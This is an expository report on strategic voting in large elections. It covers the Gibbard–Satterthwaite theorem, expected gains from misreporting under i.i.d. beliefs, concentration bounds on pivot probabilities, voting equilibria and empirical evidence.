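# Approximate strategy-proofness of voting rules in large elections when other voters are believed to be i.i.d.

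## The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and the voter who does not know the other ballots

Strategic voting means misstating one's preferences on a ballot to get a better outcome. The central result about it in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s. It shows that when at least three candidates can win, any voting rule that is neither random nor a dictatorship gives some voter, in some election, a reason to misstate her preferences. The theorem concerns a voter who could see every other ballot before filling in her own, whereas voters in large elections have at best an idea of how opinion divides. It does not address how much such voters can expect to gain from a false ballot, or how quickly that gain shrinks as the electorate grows.

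The problem arises in a small election where eleven people vote by plurality. The candidate with the most first places wins, and alphabetical order settles ties. One voter ranks C first, B second and A last. Of the other ten voters, four rank A first, four rank B first and two rank C first.

| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten other ballots | 4 | 4 | 2 | |
| With her honest ballot (C first) | 4 | 4 | 3 | A, on the tie-break |
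| With a false ballot (B first) | 4 | 5 | 2 | B |

If she votes honestly, C still loses and A, the candidate she likes least, wins. She can elect B, her second choice, by putting B first.

### The theorem and its hypotheses

A ranking is a strict order of the m candidates from best to worst, and a profile is the list of rankings that all n voters submit. A voting rule is a function f from profiles to winners or, if the rule is randomised, to lotteries over the candidates. For a given voter, N = n − 1 is the number of other voters, R is the list of their ballots, and f(P, R) is the result when the given voter submits P.

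A utility u(x) between 0 and 1 measures how much the voter values a win by candidate x. The utility function is consistent with her ranking if u(x) > u(y) exactly when she ranks x above y. This report uses these conventions, which come from *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (Leung, Lui and Pass, 2018).

A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can do better by submitting a false ranking, whatever the other ballots are. In symbols, u(f(P, R)) ≥ u(f(P′, R)) for every true ranking P, every false ranking P′, every R and every u consistent with P. For a randomised rule, both sides are expected utilities. A rule is dictatorial if one fixed voter's favourite wins at every profile.

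Suppose there are at least three candidates, voters may submit any ranking, and f is deterministic and onto, meaning that each candidate wins at some profile. If f is strategy-proof, it is dictatorial. Gibbard proved this in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and Mark Satterthwaite independently reached the same result in 1975. Conversely, every dictatorial rule is strategy-proof, because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else's ballot affects the outcome.

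Drop any one of the hypotheses and a decent rule, or at least a non-dictatorial one, slips through.

With two candidates, majority rule is strategy-proof, since a vote for the candidate one likes less can only help that candidate. If the rule need not be onto, it can be strategy-proof with any number of candidates, because it can fix two of them in advance and hold a majority vote between those two. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) therefore states the theorem for rules with at least three alternatives in their range, which covers both the requirement of three candidates and the requirement that the rule be onto.

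A rule that draws a voter at random and elects her favourite candidate is strategy-proof, because a ballot counts only if its owner is drawn. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) shows that chance allows little else, since every strategy-proof randomised rule is a lottery over rules that depend on a single ballot and rules that choose from a fixed pair of candidates.

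The theorem also depends on voters being free to submit any ranking. Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, point to work by Hervé Moulin on single-peaked preferences, where the candidates stand on a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from her favourite. If an odd number of voters name their favourites and the median one wins, a voter whose favourite lies to the left of the median can move it only by naming someone to its right, which moves it further from her favourite.

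### Why one profile is enough

A voting rule is not strategy-proof if even one voter can gain by lying, given even one possible list of other ballots. The 4–4–2 split in the election above is therefore enough to show that plurality fails. It would be enough even if no other split of ten votes were exploitable and no real electorate had ever come near it. Azevedo and Budish (2016), who study auctions and school places in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, call strategy-proofness "an extremely strong requirement" for this reason. The theorem establishes that an exploitable profile exists, but not how common such profiles are or whether a voter could recognise one.

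Strategy-proofness is the benchmark for any weaker guarantee, and the obvious way to weaken it is to tolerate small gains from lying. Birrell and Pass argue that people often won't lie for a small gain, because lying is psychologically uncomfortable and working out the best lie takes effort. A rule is ε-strategy-proof for every profile if no voter, at any profile and with any utility function consistent with their true ranking, gains more than ε by submitting a false ranking.

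For deterministic rules this tolerance buys nothing. Let f be deterministic, onto and non-dictatorial, with at least three candidates. By the theorem there is a profile at which some voter can replace the winner x by a candidate y whom she ranks higher. The definition covers every utility function consistent with her ranking, so choose one that puts y and everyone she ranks above y within η of 1, and x and everyone she ranks below x within η of 0. Her gain is then at least 1 − 2η. Since η can be as small as one likes, the rule is not ε-strategy-proof for every profile for any ε below 1. Birrell and Pass record this as a corollary of the theorem: among deterministic rules, only dictatorships are ε-strategy-proof in this sense. (Randomised rules do have room here, because a single ballot may shift a lottery only slightly.)

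The argument uses extreme utilities, but a successful lie has a minimum gain even when utilities are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The lie moves the winner up at least one place in the voter's ranking, which is worth at least 1/(m − 1), or a third of the whole scale with four candidates. If a bound on the gain from lying must hold at every profile, then adding voters cannot bring it below this minimum for a deterministic rule that can be manipulated.

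Some people are bothered by the dependence on utilities. In the opening election, two voters can both rank the candidates C, B, A, yet the move from A to B is worth nearly everything to one who likes B and C about equally and almost nothing to one who finds A and B equally bad. Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, therefore drop utilities and ask how many extra copies of her honest ballot would serve a voter at least as well as her best lie. In the example she needs two, which give C five votes and the win. Under plurality, the most she could need is (n − 1)/2 rounded up, or about half the electorate.

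Under the Borda count, where a candidate earns m − j points for each ballot that places her j-th, the worst case is m − 2 copies, however many people vote. No rule that is onto and anonymous (its outcome depends only on how many voters submit each ranking) can guarantee fewer across all electorate sizes. This measure refines the theorem by distinguishing rules that the theorem groups together. But because it takes the maximum over profiles, it still measures what a voter could do if she knew all the other ballots.

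### A voter with a belief

The other way to weaken the benchmark is to keep the utilities but drop the assumption that the voter knows the other ballots. The voter instead has a belief, which in general is a probability distribution over R, the whole list of other ballots. A rule is strategy-proof exactly when honest voting is optimal under every such belief, including certainty about R, so a weaker condition requires restricting the beliefs.

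An i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") belief is a single distribution φ over the m! possible rankings, with each of the N other ballots assumed to be an independent draw from φ. It roughly describes someone who has read a good poll, trusts it, and has no information about how any particular neighbour will vote. Azevedo and Budish defend this sort of restriction by arguing that people in a large market may have a sense, possibly wrong, of the distribution of preferences, but do not know the exact realisation.

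The i.i.d. assumption allows a voter to think that the others differ from one another. Suppose she thinks that each of them comes from the city with probability 0.6 and from the countryside with probability 0.4, independently of the rest, and that the two places vote differently. Her φ is then the weighted average of the two distributions, as Leung, Lui and Pass (2014) observe in *Voting with Coarse Beliefs*. But the assumption fails if she is uncertain about φ itself. If she thinks the poll may be off, the same error would affect her estimate of every ballot, so she no longer regards the ballots as independent.

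Given a voting rule f, a true ranking P, a consistent utility function u and an i.i.d. belief φ, the expected gain is

G(φ) = max over P′ of Σ φ(r₁) · φ(r₂) · … · φ(r_N) · [u(f(P′, r)) − u(f(P, r))],

where the sum runs over all lists r = (r₁, …, r_N) of other ballots. The maximum includes P′ = P, so the expected gain is never negative, and it is zero exactly when honesty is optimal. For an anonymous rule the sum shortens a good deal, because only the number of ballots of each kind matters.

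Return to the eleven voters and suppose that the supporter of C does not know the counts. She believes that each other voter puts A first with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.2. Her utilities are 1 for C, 0.9 for B and 0 for A. Putting B first is the only lie worth considering, since a vote for A can never help her. It changes the winner in these cases:

| Effect of the lie | Other ballots (A–B–C) | Probability | Change in utility |
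|---|---|---|---|
| B wins instead of A | 4–4–2, 5–5–0 | 0.109 | +0.9 |
| B wins instead of C | 3–3–4, 2–4–4, 1–4–5, 0–5–5 | 0.053 | −0.1 |
| A wins instead of C | 4–2–4, 5–0–5 | 0.021 | −1 |
| None | all others | 0.816 | 0 |

Her expected gain is about 0.071, compared with 0.9 if she knew the split was 4–4–2. The lie can now hurt her, because in some splits an honest vote would have elected C. If her utility for B were only 0.1, the same lie would lower her expected utility by 0.058, so she would vote honestly and her expected gain would be zero.

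A voter who believes the other ballots are i.i.d. can be certain of them only if she thinks they are all the same, so she cannot have the certainty of the opening example. Of all i.i.d. beliefs, the one in the table gives a 4–4–2 split the highest probability, because its probabilities match the split's proportions, and that probability is only 0.083.

### Three readings of "approximately strategy-proof"

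When voters have only beliefs about the other ballots, "no voter gains more than ε" can have several meanings, and papers with similar wording do not always use the same one.

| The guarantee holds | What it requires |
|---|---|
| for every profile | at each list R of other ballots, the gain is at most ε |
| for one fixed belief as n grows | given φ and ε, there is an n₀ such that G(φ) ≤ ε whenever n ≥ n₀ |
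| for all beliefs in a class | one function ε(n) such that, once n is large enough, G(φ) ≤ ε(n) for every φ in the class |

Birrell and Pass require the guarantee to hold for every profile. Azevedo and Budish require it for each i.i.d. distribution with full support (every possible report has positive probability), and they let n₀ depend on the distribution. Leung and colleagues, in their paper on coarse beliefs, require a single ε(n) for all i.i.d. beliefs whose probabilities are all multiples of some number no smaller than α. The required electorate grows as α shrinks, but only polynomially in 1/α.

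A guarantee for every profile implies the other two, because the expected gain from a given lie is an average of its gains at particular profiles, and that average cannot exceed ε if none of those gains does. The converse is false. In all but the smallest electorates, some profile has A and B tied for first with C behind, so plurality does not satisfy the guarantee for every profile with any ε below 1, however small the expected gain. Azevedo and Budish find the same pattern among market mechanisms. A uniform-price auction, in which all winners pay the market-clearing price, passes their test but fails the profile-by-profile one, since a single bid can change the price at some profiles even in a huge market.

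A guarantee for each fixed belief is weaker than a bound over a class of beliefs. Suppose the voter expects A and B to share all the other first places, with A's share at ½ + d. For any fixed d above zero, A's expected lead grows in proportion to N, and a tie becomes very unlikely. A smaller d requires a larger electorate, so no single electorate size works for every d. The definition for a fixed belief doesn't require one, but a bound over all i.i.d. beliefs has to cover the worst φ at each n, including the case d = 0, where A and B have equal expected shares. Someone choosing a rule for 10,000 voters whose beliefs she does not know needs the bound over a class, because knowing that some n₀ exists doesn't show whether 10,000 voters are enough.

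### Why the expected gain is at most the chance of being pivotal

All of these expected gains have a common ceiling, and it takes only a few lines to find. Call a voter's ballot pivotal, given the other ballots R, if she could change the winner by submitting a different one. Let f be deterministic, fix any false ranking P′, and consider the difference

D(R) = u(f(P′, R)) − u(f(P, R)).

If P and P′ lead to the same winner at R, then D(R) = 0. If they lead to different winners, D(R) is at most 1, because utilities lie between 0 and 1, and her ballot is pivotal at R. Averaging over R gives

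E[D(R)] ≤ Pr[f(P′, R) ≠ f(P, R)] ≤ Pr[her ballot is pivotal].

The right-hand side does not depend on P′ or u, so it bounds the expected gain for every utility function and every lie. Birrell and Pass prove a counterpart for randomised rules that holds at every profile. If no voter can shift the lottery over winners by more than ξ in statistical distance (half the sum of the absolute changes in the candidates' probabilities), then no voter gains more than 2ξ.

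The argument does not use independence, so the inequality holds for any belief. Independence helps in estimating the right-hand side. Under an i.i.d. belief, each candidate's tally is a sum of N independent terms, so a concentration bound such as Chernoff's or Hoeffding's limits the chance that the tally is far from its mean. If a single ballot could change the outcome only when a tally is far from its mean, the expected gain must be tiny.

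This upper bound can be well above the actual expected gain. In the example, the lie changes the winner with probability 0.184, but the expected gain is only 0.071 because a change of winner is seldom worth the full 1 and some changes leave the voter worse off. Majority rule between two candidates is the extreme case, since a voter in a close race may have a fair chance of being pivotal but still gains nothing by lying.

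## Plurality when the voter expects a clear winner

When a voter believes that one candidate is well ahead, her chance of being pivotal drops fast, and so does the upper bound on her expected gain. Suppose the supporter of C from the eleven-person election votes in a larger one, still under plurality with ties broken alphabetically. She ranks C first, B second and A last, with utilities 1, 0.9 and 0. Based on a poll, she believes that each of the N other voters independently puts A first with probability 0.45, B with probability 0.40 and C with probability 0.15.

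Let D be the number of other ballots for A minus the number for B. D is a sum of N independent terms, each equal to 1, −1 or 0 for a ballot for A, B or C. Its mean is Ng, where g = 0.05 is the probability of a ballot for A minus that of a ballot for B. With 10,000 other voters, she expects A to lead B by 500 votes, with a standard deviation of about 92. If D is 1 or more, her ballot cannot make B beat A, because at best it creates a tie, which A wins. Her ballot can affect the race between A and B only if D ≤ 0, which is more than five standard deviations below the mean.

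### Hoeffding's and Chernoff's inequalities

Suppose that X₁, …, X_N are independent, that each X_i always lies between a_i and b_i, and that S is their sum. Hoeffding's inequality, in the form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, is that for any t > 0

Pr[S − E[S] ≥ t] ≤ exp(−2t² / Σ(b_i − a_i)²).

Replacing each X_i by −X_i gives the same bound on the chance that S falls t or more below its mean. The terms of D lie between −1 and 1, so each (b_i − a_i)² is 4 and they add up to 4N. For D to reach 0 it has to fall Ng below its mean. Putting t = Ng gives

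Pr[D ≤ 0] ≤ exp(−2N²g² / 4N) = exp(−Ng²/2).

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of each term. Chernoff's uses the whole distribution. For a sum S, any number a and any t > 0,

Pr[S ≤ a] ≤ e^(ta) · E[e^(−tS)],

and one then picks the t that makes the right-hand side smallest. The mean E[e^(−tS)] is the moment generating function of S, evaluated at −t. To prove the inequality, note first that S ≤ a holds exactly when e^(−tS) ≥ e^(−ta). Then apply Markov's inequality, which Diochnos (2020), in *Tools for Bounding Probabilities*, lists among the basic tools: the chance that a non-negative variable reaches a level α is at most its mean divided by α. Here the variable is e^(−tS) and the level is e^(−ta).

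For D the relevant a is 0. Because the ballots are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means, and

E[e^(−tD)] = (p_A e^(−t) + p_B e^t + p_C)^N.

The bracket is smallest when e^(2t) = p_A/p_B. At that t its first two terms both equal √(p_A p_B), so the bracket is 2√(p_A p_B) + p_C. Since p_C = 1 − p_A − p_B, this equals 1 − (√p_A − √p_B)², and therefore

Pr[D ≤ 0] ≤ (1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²)^N.

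In the example the bracket is 0.99853, so Chernoff's bound shrinks by a factor of e for roughly every 680 extra voters, compared with every 800 for Hoeffding's bound. Chernoff's bound shrinks faster because it accounts for the ballots cast for C, which cannot help B close the gap. The quantity (√p_A − √p_B)² is very nearly g²/(2(p_A + p_B)), which is g²/2 divided by 0.85, the share of the electorate that votes for A or B.

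(If ties went to B instead of A, her ballot could matter when D = 1 as well. Chernoff's bound would then grow by a factor √(p_A/p_B), about 1.06, which changes nothing of interest.)

### How large the electorate has to be

The next table gives both bounds for this belief and for a closer race with probabilities 0.435, 0.415 and 0.15. The last column estimates the chance of an exact tie between A and B, the only case in which switching from C to B makes B win instead of A.

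| Gap g | Other voters | Hoeffding's bound | Chernoff's bound | Chance of an exact A–B tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.02 | 10,000 | 0.135 | 0.095 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.05 | 1,000,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁵⁴³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁴⁰ | 9 × 10⁻⁶⁴⁴ |
| 0.02 | 1,000,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰³ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁶ |

The bounds are looser than the figures in the last column because they cover every list of ballots in which B ties or leads. Dividing Chernoff's bound by about 2.3√N gives the approximate probability of an exact tie, because the optimal t in effect reweights the election into an even one, where an exact tie has a chance of only about 1/(2.3√N).

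In the second row, with 10,000 voters and a gap of two percentage points, neither bound is much use, and the chance of a tie is one in 2,400. A gap is clear only when it is several times 1/√N, which is one percentage point for 10,000 voters. Halving the gap quadruples the number of voters needed for the same Hoeffding bound, so a bound of one in a million requires about 11,000 voters for a gap of 0.05, about 69,000 for a gap of 0.02 and about 276,000 for a gap of 0.01.

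Statements about orders of magnitude can therefore mislead. Leung and colleagues, borrowing an example from Chamberlain and Rothschild, consider a two-candidate race in which each other voter backs A with probability 0.51, and they put the chance of casting the pivotal vote on the order of e^(−n). The probability does fall exponentially, but the constant in the exponent is about 0.0002. Chernoff's bound is still 0.135 with 10,000 voters, and it reaches 10⁻⁸⁷ only with a million.

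### More candidates, and many beliefs at once

With m candidates, A stays the winner whatever the voter does unless some rival draws level. The union bound, by which the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, then gives

Pr[pivotal] ≤ Σ exp(−N g_k²/2) ≤ (m − 1) exp(−Ng²/2),

where the sum runs over A's rivals, g_k is A's expected lead over rival k as a share of the vote, and g is the smallest of these leads. In the example C's term is exp(−450) with 10,000 other voters, so only B's term counts. Even nine rivals all trailing by five points would cost little. The bound would be nine times larger than with one rival, and about 1,800 more voters would bring it back down.

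The right-hand side depends on the belief only through g, so the bound holds with ε(n) = (m − 1) exp(−(n − 1)g²/2) for every i.i.d. belief in which some candidate leads by at least g. Carroll (2013), in *A Quantitative Approach to Incentives*, proves a more general result. It covers any list of strict linear inequalities on the candidates' vote shares, such as "A's share exceeds B's", and any closed set of beliefs whose expected shares satisfy all of them. The chance that the actual shares break at least one of the inequalities then falls exponentially in the number of voters, with a single rate that holds for every belief in the set.

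Carroll's proof bounds, without the moment generating function, the chance that one candidate's tally takes a particular value far from its mean. He finds a κ < 1 such that this chance is at most κ^N, then sums over all candidates and all N + 1 possible tallies. A companion lemma gives an explicit rate: if each voter backs a candidate with probability α, the chance that exactly K of N voters do so is at most exp(−N(α − K/N)²/2). For fixed K, the logarithm of that chance is largest at α = K/N, where it is at most zero. Its second derivative in α is at most −N everywhere, so the logarithm is at most −N(α − K/N)²/2. Carroll notes that Hoeffding's inequality has a better constant, but his own argument takes only a few lines.

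The class of beliefs has to exclude those with no clear leader, because a voter who expects a tied race can gain much more by misreporting, on the order of 1/√N.

### A tiny gain is still a gain

All these bounds limit the expected gain without making it zero. A voter who maximises expected utility prefers any positive gain, however small, to none.

For the supporter of C, the gain is positive. Voting for B helps her when A and B tie, and it can hurt her only when C would have won with her honest vote, which requires C to have at least as many of the other ballots as A and at least as many as B. To bound the chance of that, multiply together a factor for each other ballot: 2/3 if it is for A, 3/4 if it is for B, and 2 if it is for C. Whenever C is level with or ahead of both rivals, the product is at least 1. By Markov's inequality and independence, the chance of this is therefore at most

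(0.45 · 2/3 + 0.40 · 3/4 + 0.15 · 2)^N = (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3)^N = 0.9^N.

The chance that C ties for first falls exponentially at a rate of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 per voter, while the chance of an A–B tie falls at a rate of only about 0.0015. The rate for C is that of a three-way tie, because C must catch both A and B. The chance that C catches A falls more slowly, at a rate of 0.084, but the most likely way for that to happen leaves B ahead of both.

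With 10,000 other voters, the chance that A and B tie is about 10⁻⁹, and the chance that C ties for first is below 10⁻⁴⁵⁷. Her best ballot depends on the ratio of the second chance to the first. If her ballot matters at all, it almost surely matters between A and B, so she should vote for B unless the difference between B and A is worth less to her than that ratio, on a utility scale from 0 to 1. The ratio is already below 0.001 with 100 other voters and is about 10⁻⁴³ with 1,000. In a very small electorate, voting for B can backfire, since an honest vote may elect C. In an electorate of a hundred or more, this voter does best to vote for B, and the case for B gets stronger as voters are added.

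In *Large Poisson games*, Myerson (2000) proves a general theorem about how fast the probabilities of events go to zero as the expected number of players grows, when the actual number is random. In that model, the exponent for a tie between two candidates is exactly (√p_A − √p_B)² per expected voter, almost the same as in the i.i.d. case.

### Voting equilibria

Myerson (1999) states this old objection in *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems*, arguing that a rational voter knows his vote can matter only if there is a close race, so he should vote as if there were one. Myerson distinguishes a candidate's strength, her chance of winning, from her seriousness, her chance of being in a close race. Here C is the weaker of the two likely losers, so she is also much less serious than B.

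Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, turned this into a theory of the whole electorate. Suppose the voter thinks that candidates x and y will be in a close race with probability p_xy. Under plurality, voting for x is worth Σ p_xy (u(x) − u(y)) to her, where the sum runs over the other candidates y, and she votes for the candidate with the highest total. If a larger electorate shrinks all the p_xy by the same factor, the order of the totals stays the same, and so does her vote. For the supporter of C, only p_AB is non-negligible, so a vote for B is worth roughly 0.9 p_AB, a vote for C roughly 0, and a vote for A roughly −0.9 p_AB.

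In a voting equilibrium, everyone votes optimally given the perceived chances of close races between candidates, and those chances are consistent with the resulting scores. Consistency requires that if x is expected to score higher than y, a close race between y and any third candidate is vanishingly unlikely compared with one between x and that third candidate. Myerson and Weber prove that an equilibrium always exists. There are often several.

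Suppose 45 per cent of voters rank A first, 40 per cent rank the candidates B, C, A, and 15 per cent rank them C, B, A. If everyone expects a race between A and B, C's supporters vote for B, who wins with 55 per cent, and the expectation was right. If everyone instead expects a race between A and C, B's supporters vote for C, who wins with 55 per cent because of that expectation, even though she is the first choice of the fewest voters.

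There is also an equilibrium with three serious candidates, of a type Gary Cox described in 1994. *On the Theory of Strategic Voting* (Myatt 2004) explains that exactly enough supporters of the second candidate switch to the third to leave the two almost level. In the example, B and C would each have about 27.5 per cent, and A would win with 45, although 55 per cent of voters rank A last. Neither B nor C is clearly the stronger challenger to A, so voters have less reason to switch. Myerson regards such equilibria as unstable. If either B or C loses a little support, she becomes a less serious contender, and more of her supporters leave.

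The original belief fits poorly with these equilibria, because under it 15 per cent of the others vote for C, who is almost certain not to be in a close race. If all of C's supporters reasoned as the voter does, C would get no votes. A voter who holds the 0.45–0.40–0.15 belief and votes for B must therefore think that many others either vote honestly or see the race differently.

Ignoring the size of the gain can also lead to a bad outcome. Myerson imagines an election with two parties on the left and two on the right, where each side has an older, corrupt party and a newer, clean one. About half the voters lean each way. If everyone expects the two corrupt parties to lead, then even a voter who cares more about corruption than ideology votes for the corrupt party on her side, because her vote is far more likely to decide between the two corrupt parties than between a corrupt party and a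 clean one. All voters would prefer the equilibrium in which the clean parties lead, but no single voter can bring it about.

### How many voters switch

If all voters reasoned this way and knew the vote shares, the third candidate would get almost nothing. Myatt collects evidence that this is not what happens. In the 1970 Senate election in New York, two liberals, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, ran against the conservative James Buckley:

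| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buckley | 2,288,190 | 39% |
| Ottinger | 2,171,232 | 37% |
| Goodell | 1,434,472 | 24% |

Buckley beat Ottinger by just under 117,000 votes. If one in twelve of Goodell's voters had switched to Ottinger, Ottinger would have won. A Goodell voter who knew the final shares and treated the ballots as i.i.d. would have found that the exponent for a tie for first involving Goodell was about eighty times the exponent for a Buckley–Ottinger tie, so the sign argument overwhelmingly favored switching. She would also have found that the chance of a Buckley–Ottinger tie was below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. Well over a million people still voted for Goodell. It is unknown how many others preferred him but voted for someone else, because the returns record votes and not rankings.

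Myatt's figures for Britain suggest substantial but far from complete switching. In the 1997 general election, the Conservatives won between a third and a half of the three-party vote in 270 of the 529 English constituencies. In those seats their opponents could beat them only by concentrating their votes on either Labour or the Liberal Democrats. Myatt calibrates a model of strategic voting to that election and concludes that such voting may have lost the Conservatives nearly 50 seats. He did not count strategic voters, and he says that he attempts no real empirical analysis. But if the figure is roughly right, many people voted strategically for a gain that these bounds put close to zero.

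Other evidence comes from the number of serious candidates. Japan long elected legislators in districts with one to six seats, where each voter chose one candidate and the top vote-getters won. The same logic predicts that about one more candidate than there are seats will get most of the votes, and Myerson cites work by Steven Reed and by Cox that found this pattern. India is an exception to the two-party prediction. According to Myatt, William Riker's explanation was that one candidate there could beat every rival head to head, which made strategic voting futile. This evidence is not a clean measure of voters' behaviour, because parties that expect to lose may decide not to stand.

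It seems that some voters respond to the sign of the gain and many do not. Myatt explains this mixture by dropping the assumption that everyone knows the vote shares, which changes the chances of a tie. There are also reasons why a voter who knows the shares might stay with C.

### Reasons to vote honestly anyway

The simplest reasons, which Birrell and Pass give, are that voters may ignore small gains because lying is uncomfortable and finding the best lie takes effort. Schummer (1999), in *Almost-dominant Strategy Implementation*, adds the burden of gathering information about the others. Carroll compares voting rules by the largest expected gain they allow, and also assumes that voters ignore small gains.

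The premise is easier to judge in dollars. Suppose the voter's whole utility scale, from A winning to C winning, is worth $10,000. With 10,000 other voters and a gap of 0.05, the lie is worth less than 0.002 cents. Hardly anyone would think about a gain that small. With a gap of 0.02, the lie is worth about $3.70, and it is less clear that she would ignore it.

The cost argument proves too much, because it also implies that the voter would stay home. In the calculus of voting, a standard model of turnout, a person votes only if the chance of being pivotal times the benefit, plus a sense of duty, is at least the cost. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) includes in that cost both the effort of getting and processing information and the trip to the polls. If a five-hundredth of a cent is too little to make her think about her ballot, it is certainly too little to make her leave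 the house. If she votes anyway, she has some other reason, and once she is in the booth the only cost that matters is the extra cost of lying.

Under plurality, that extra effort is almost nothing. She needs to know which two candidates are ahead, and she can learn this from a newspaper. Myatt quotes Henry Droop, who wrote in 1871 that electors "usually find out" that votes for the other candidates will be thrown away. The argument from effort works better for complicated rules. *Voter Coordination in Elections* cites experiments in which people tended to report their true preferences under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates candidates one at a time, because the system was too complex to manipulate.

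A taste for honesty does not depend on the cost of calculating, but its exact form matters. Elkind, Markakis and colleagues (2014), in *Equilibria of Plurality Voting*, study "truth-biased" voters, who vote honestly whenever their ballot cannot affect the outcome, and "lazy" ones, who abstain in that case. In their model a voter can tell whether she is pivotal. Under an i.i.d. belief with full support she never can, because every tie has some positive chance, and a preference for honesty that only breaks exact indifference would never come into play. To keep her honest, lying must cost her some fixed amount c, however small. She then votes for C whenever the expected gain is below c. If c is a millionth of her utility scale and the gap is 0.05, Chernoff's bound guarantees this from about 9,400 other voters onwards. (One can also build such a cost into the voting rule, with a small lottery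 that makes honest ballots strictly better.)

But if the gain from voting strategically is so small that a slight preference for honesty can outweigh it, other slight preferences can too. A voter might enjoy backing a winner, feel she owes it to her friends to help keep A out, or want C to do well. One ballot raises C's vote share by about 1/n, which is far more than the exponentially small chance of breaking a tie, so even a faint wish for C to get a respectable result would keep her voting for C. The comparison changes when the race is nearly even and the chance of being pivotal is of order 1/√n. That may be why Myerson, in *Comparison of Scoring Rules in Poisson Voting Games* (1998), finds that equilibria can still depend on pivot probabilities when voters care about vote shares.

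Schummer also worries about judging rules by expected gain at all, because a small expected gain may be a small chance of a very large gain. That is the case here, where the lie is worth 0.9 if there is a tie. Calling a rule nearly safe because the average gain is small assumes that voters know no more than the belief allows. A voter who sees an almost complete count, for instance, no longer has an i.i.d. belief, and her expected gain could be anything up to the full value of the lie.

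Voters may also overestimate their influence. *Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2024), a study of turnout, includes a numerical example in which the perceived chance of being pivotal is 1/(m^α √N), capped at 1, where m is the margin, N the size of the electorate and α a parameter. This chance falls as a power of m and N rather than exponentially. Voters who see their influence this way could find a worthwhile gain in voting for B even when Chernoff's bound on the actual gain is extremely small. Because voters respond to the gain they perceive, the bound supports honest voting only for those who judge their influence roughly correctly.

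## The tied race as the worst belief, and how voting rules compare

The exponential bounds all rely on a gap between the leader and her nearest rival. When the gap is zero, they reduce to the trivial bound that a probability is at most 1.

Take a voter under plurality who ranks A first, C second and B last. She likes C almost as much as A, so her utilities are close to 1 for both and 0 for B. She believes that nobody else will vote for A and that each of the N others votes for B or C with probability ½. Let N be even. An honest ballot cannot elect A, and B wins an exact tie on the alphabetical tie-break. If she votes for C instead, she changes the winner exactly when the others split N/2 to N/2, and the lie can never hurt her. The chance of that split is

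N! / ((N/2)!)² · 2^(−N).

Stirling's formula approximates K! by √(2πK)(K/e)^K. After substitution, the large powers cancel and leave √(2πN)/(πN) = √(2/(πN)). For 10,000 other voters this is about 0.008, and the error bounds in Carroll's appendices show that the approximation is accurate to about one part in 30,000. If her utility scale is worth $10,000, the lie is worth about $80, compared with less than 0.002 cents when the leader was five points ahead. The gain falls only by half when the number of other voters quadruples.

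### How close counts as tied

Suppose instead that each of the others votes for B with probability (1 + g)/2 and for C with probability (1 − g)/2. The chance of an even split is then (1 − g²)^(N/2) times its value in the tied race, and this factor is close to exp(−Ng²/2). If the gap g is c/√N, the factor is about exp(−c²/2) whatever the size of the electorate.

| Gap between B and C | Chance of a tie, N = 10,000 | Chance of a tie, N = 1,000,000 |
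|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0080 | 0.00080 |
| 1/√N | 0.0048 | 0.00048 |
| 2/√N | 0.0011 | 0.00011 |
| 3/√N | 0.000089 | 0.0000089 |
| 5/√N | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

At a gap of 1/√N, the voter still has 60 per cent of the gain from an exact tie. At three times that gap, she has about 1 per cent. The exponential decay becomes dominant somewhere between these two gaps.

### Winning regions and their borders

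The scale 1/√N is easier to see in a picture. With three candidates, the vote shares under plurality are a point in a triangle whose corners stand for unanimous votes for A, B and C. The triangle divides into three regions, one where each candidate wins, and these meet at the centre. Wang, Cuff and Kulkarni use this kind of picture for many rules in *Condorcet Methods are Less Susceptible to Strategic Voting*. Each profile is a point, each rule divides the space into regions, and a successful lie changes one ballot and moves the honest profile across a border.

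A belief φ is also a point in the triangle. The actual vote shares scatter around it at distances of order 1/√N, while a single ballot moves them by only 1/n. So a ballot matters only if the shares land in a strip about 1/n wide along a border. The probability of that is about (1/n)/(1/√N), or roughly 1/√N, if φ lies on the border, and almost zero if φ is many multiples of 1/√N away.

The dangerous part of the triangle also shrinks as the number of voters grows. Beliefs in which the top two candidates are within 3/√N of each other cover about 6 per cent of its area with 10,000 voters and 0.6 per cent with a million. These percentages don't measure how often real elections are close.

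### Susceptibility

Carroll (2012), in *Approaches to mechanism design with boundedly rational agents*, defined a rule's susceptibility as the largest expected gain any voter could get from misreporting. For i.i.d. beliefs, this is the maximum over all true rankings P, false rankings P′, utility functions u consistent with P, and distributions φ. It is therefore the smallest ε(n) for which the rule is ε(n)-strategy-proof under every i.i.d. belief.

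The maximum over utility functions is easy to take. Any u with values between 0 and 1 is a weighted combination of step functions, each worth 1 on the voter's top few candidates and 0 on the rest, plus a constant. The expected gain is linear in u, so some step does at least as well as the whole combination. That leaves

σ = max Σ φ(R) · (1[f(P′, R) ∈ T] − 1[f(P, R) ∈ T]),

where φ(R) is the probability of the list R, the sum runs over all such lists, and T is the set of the voter's k favourite candidates for some k. Susceptibility is thus the most that a lie can raise the chance that somebody in T wins. (A strict ranking rules out exact indifference, so real utility functions come as close as one likes to σ without reaching it.)

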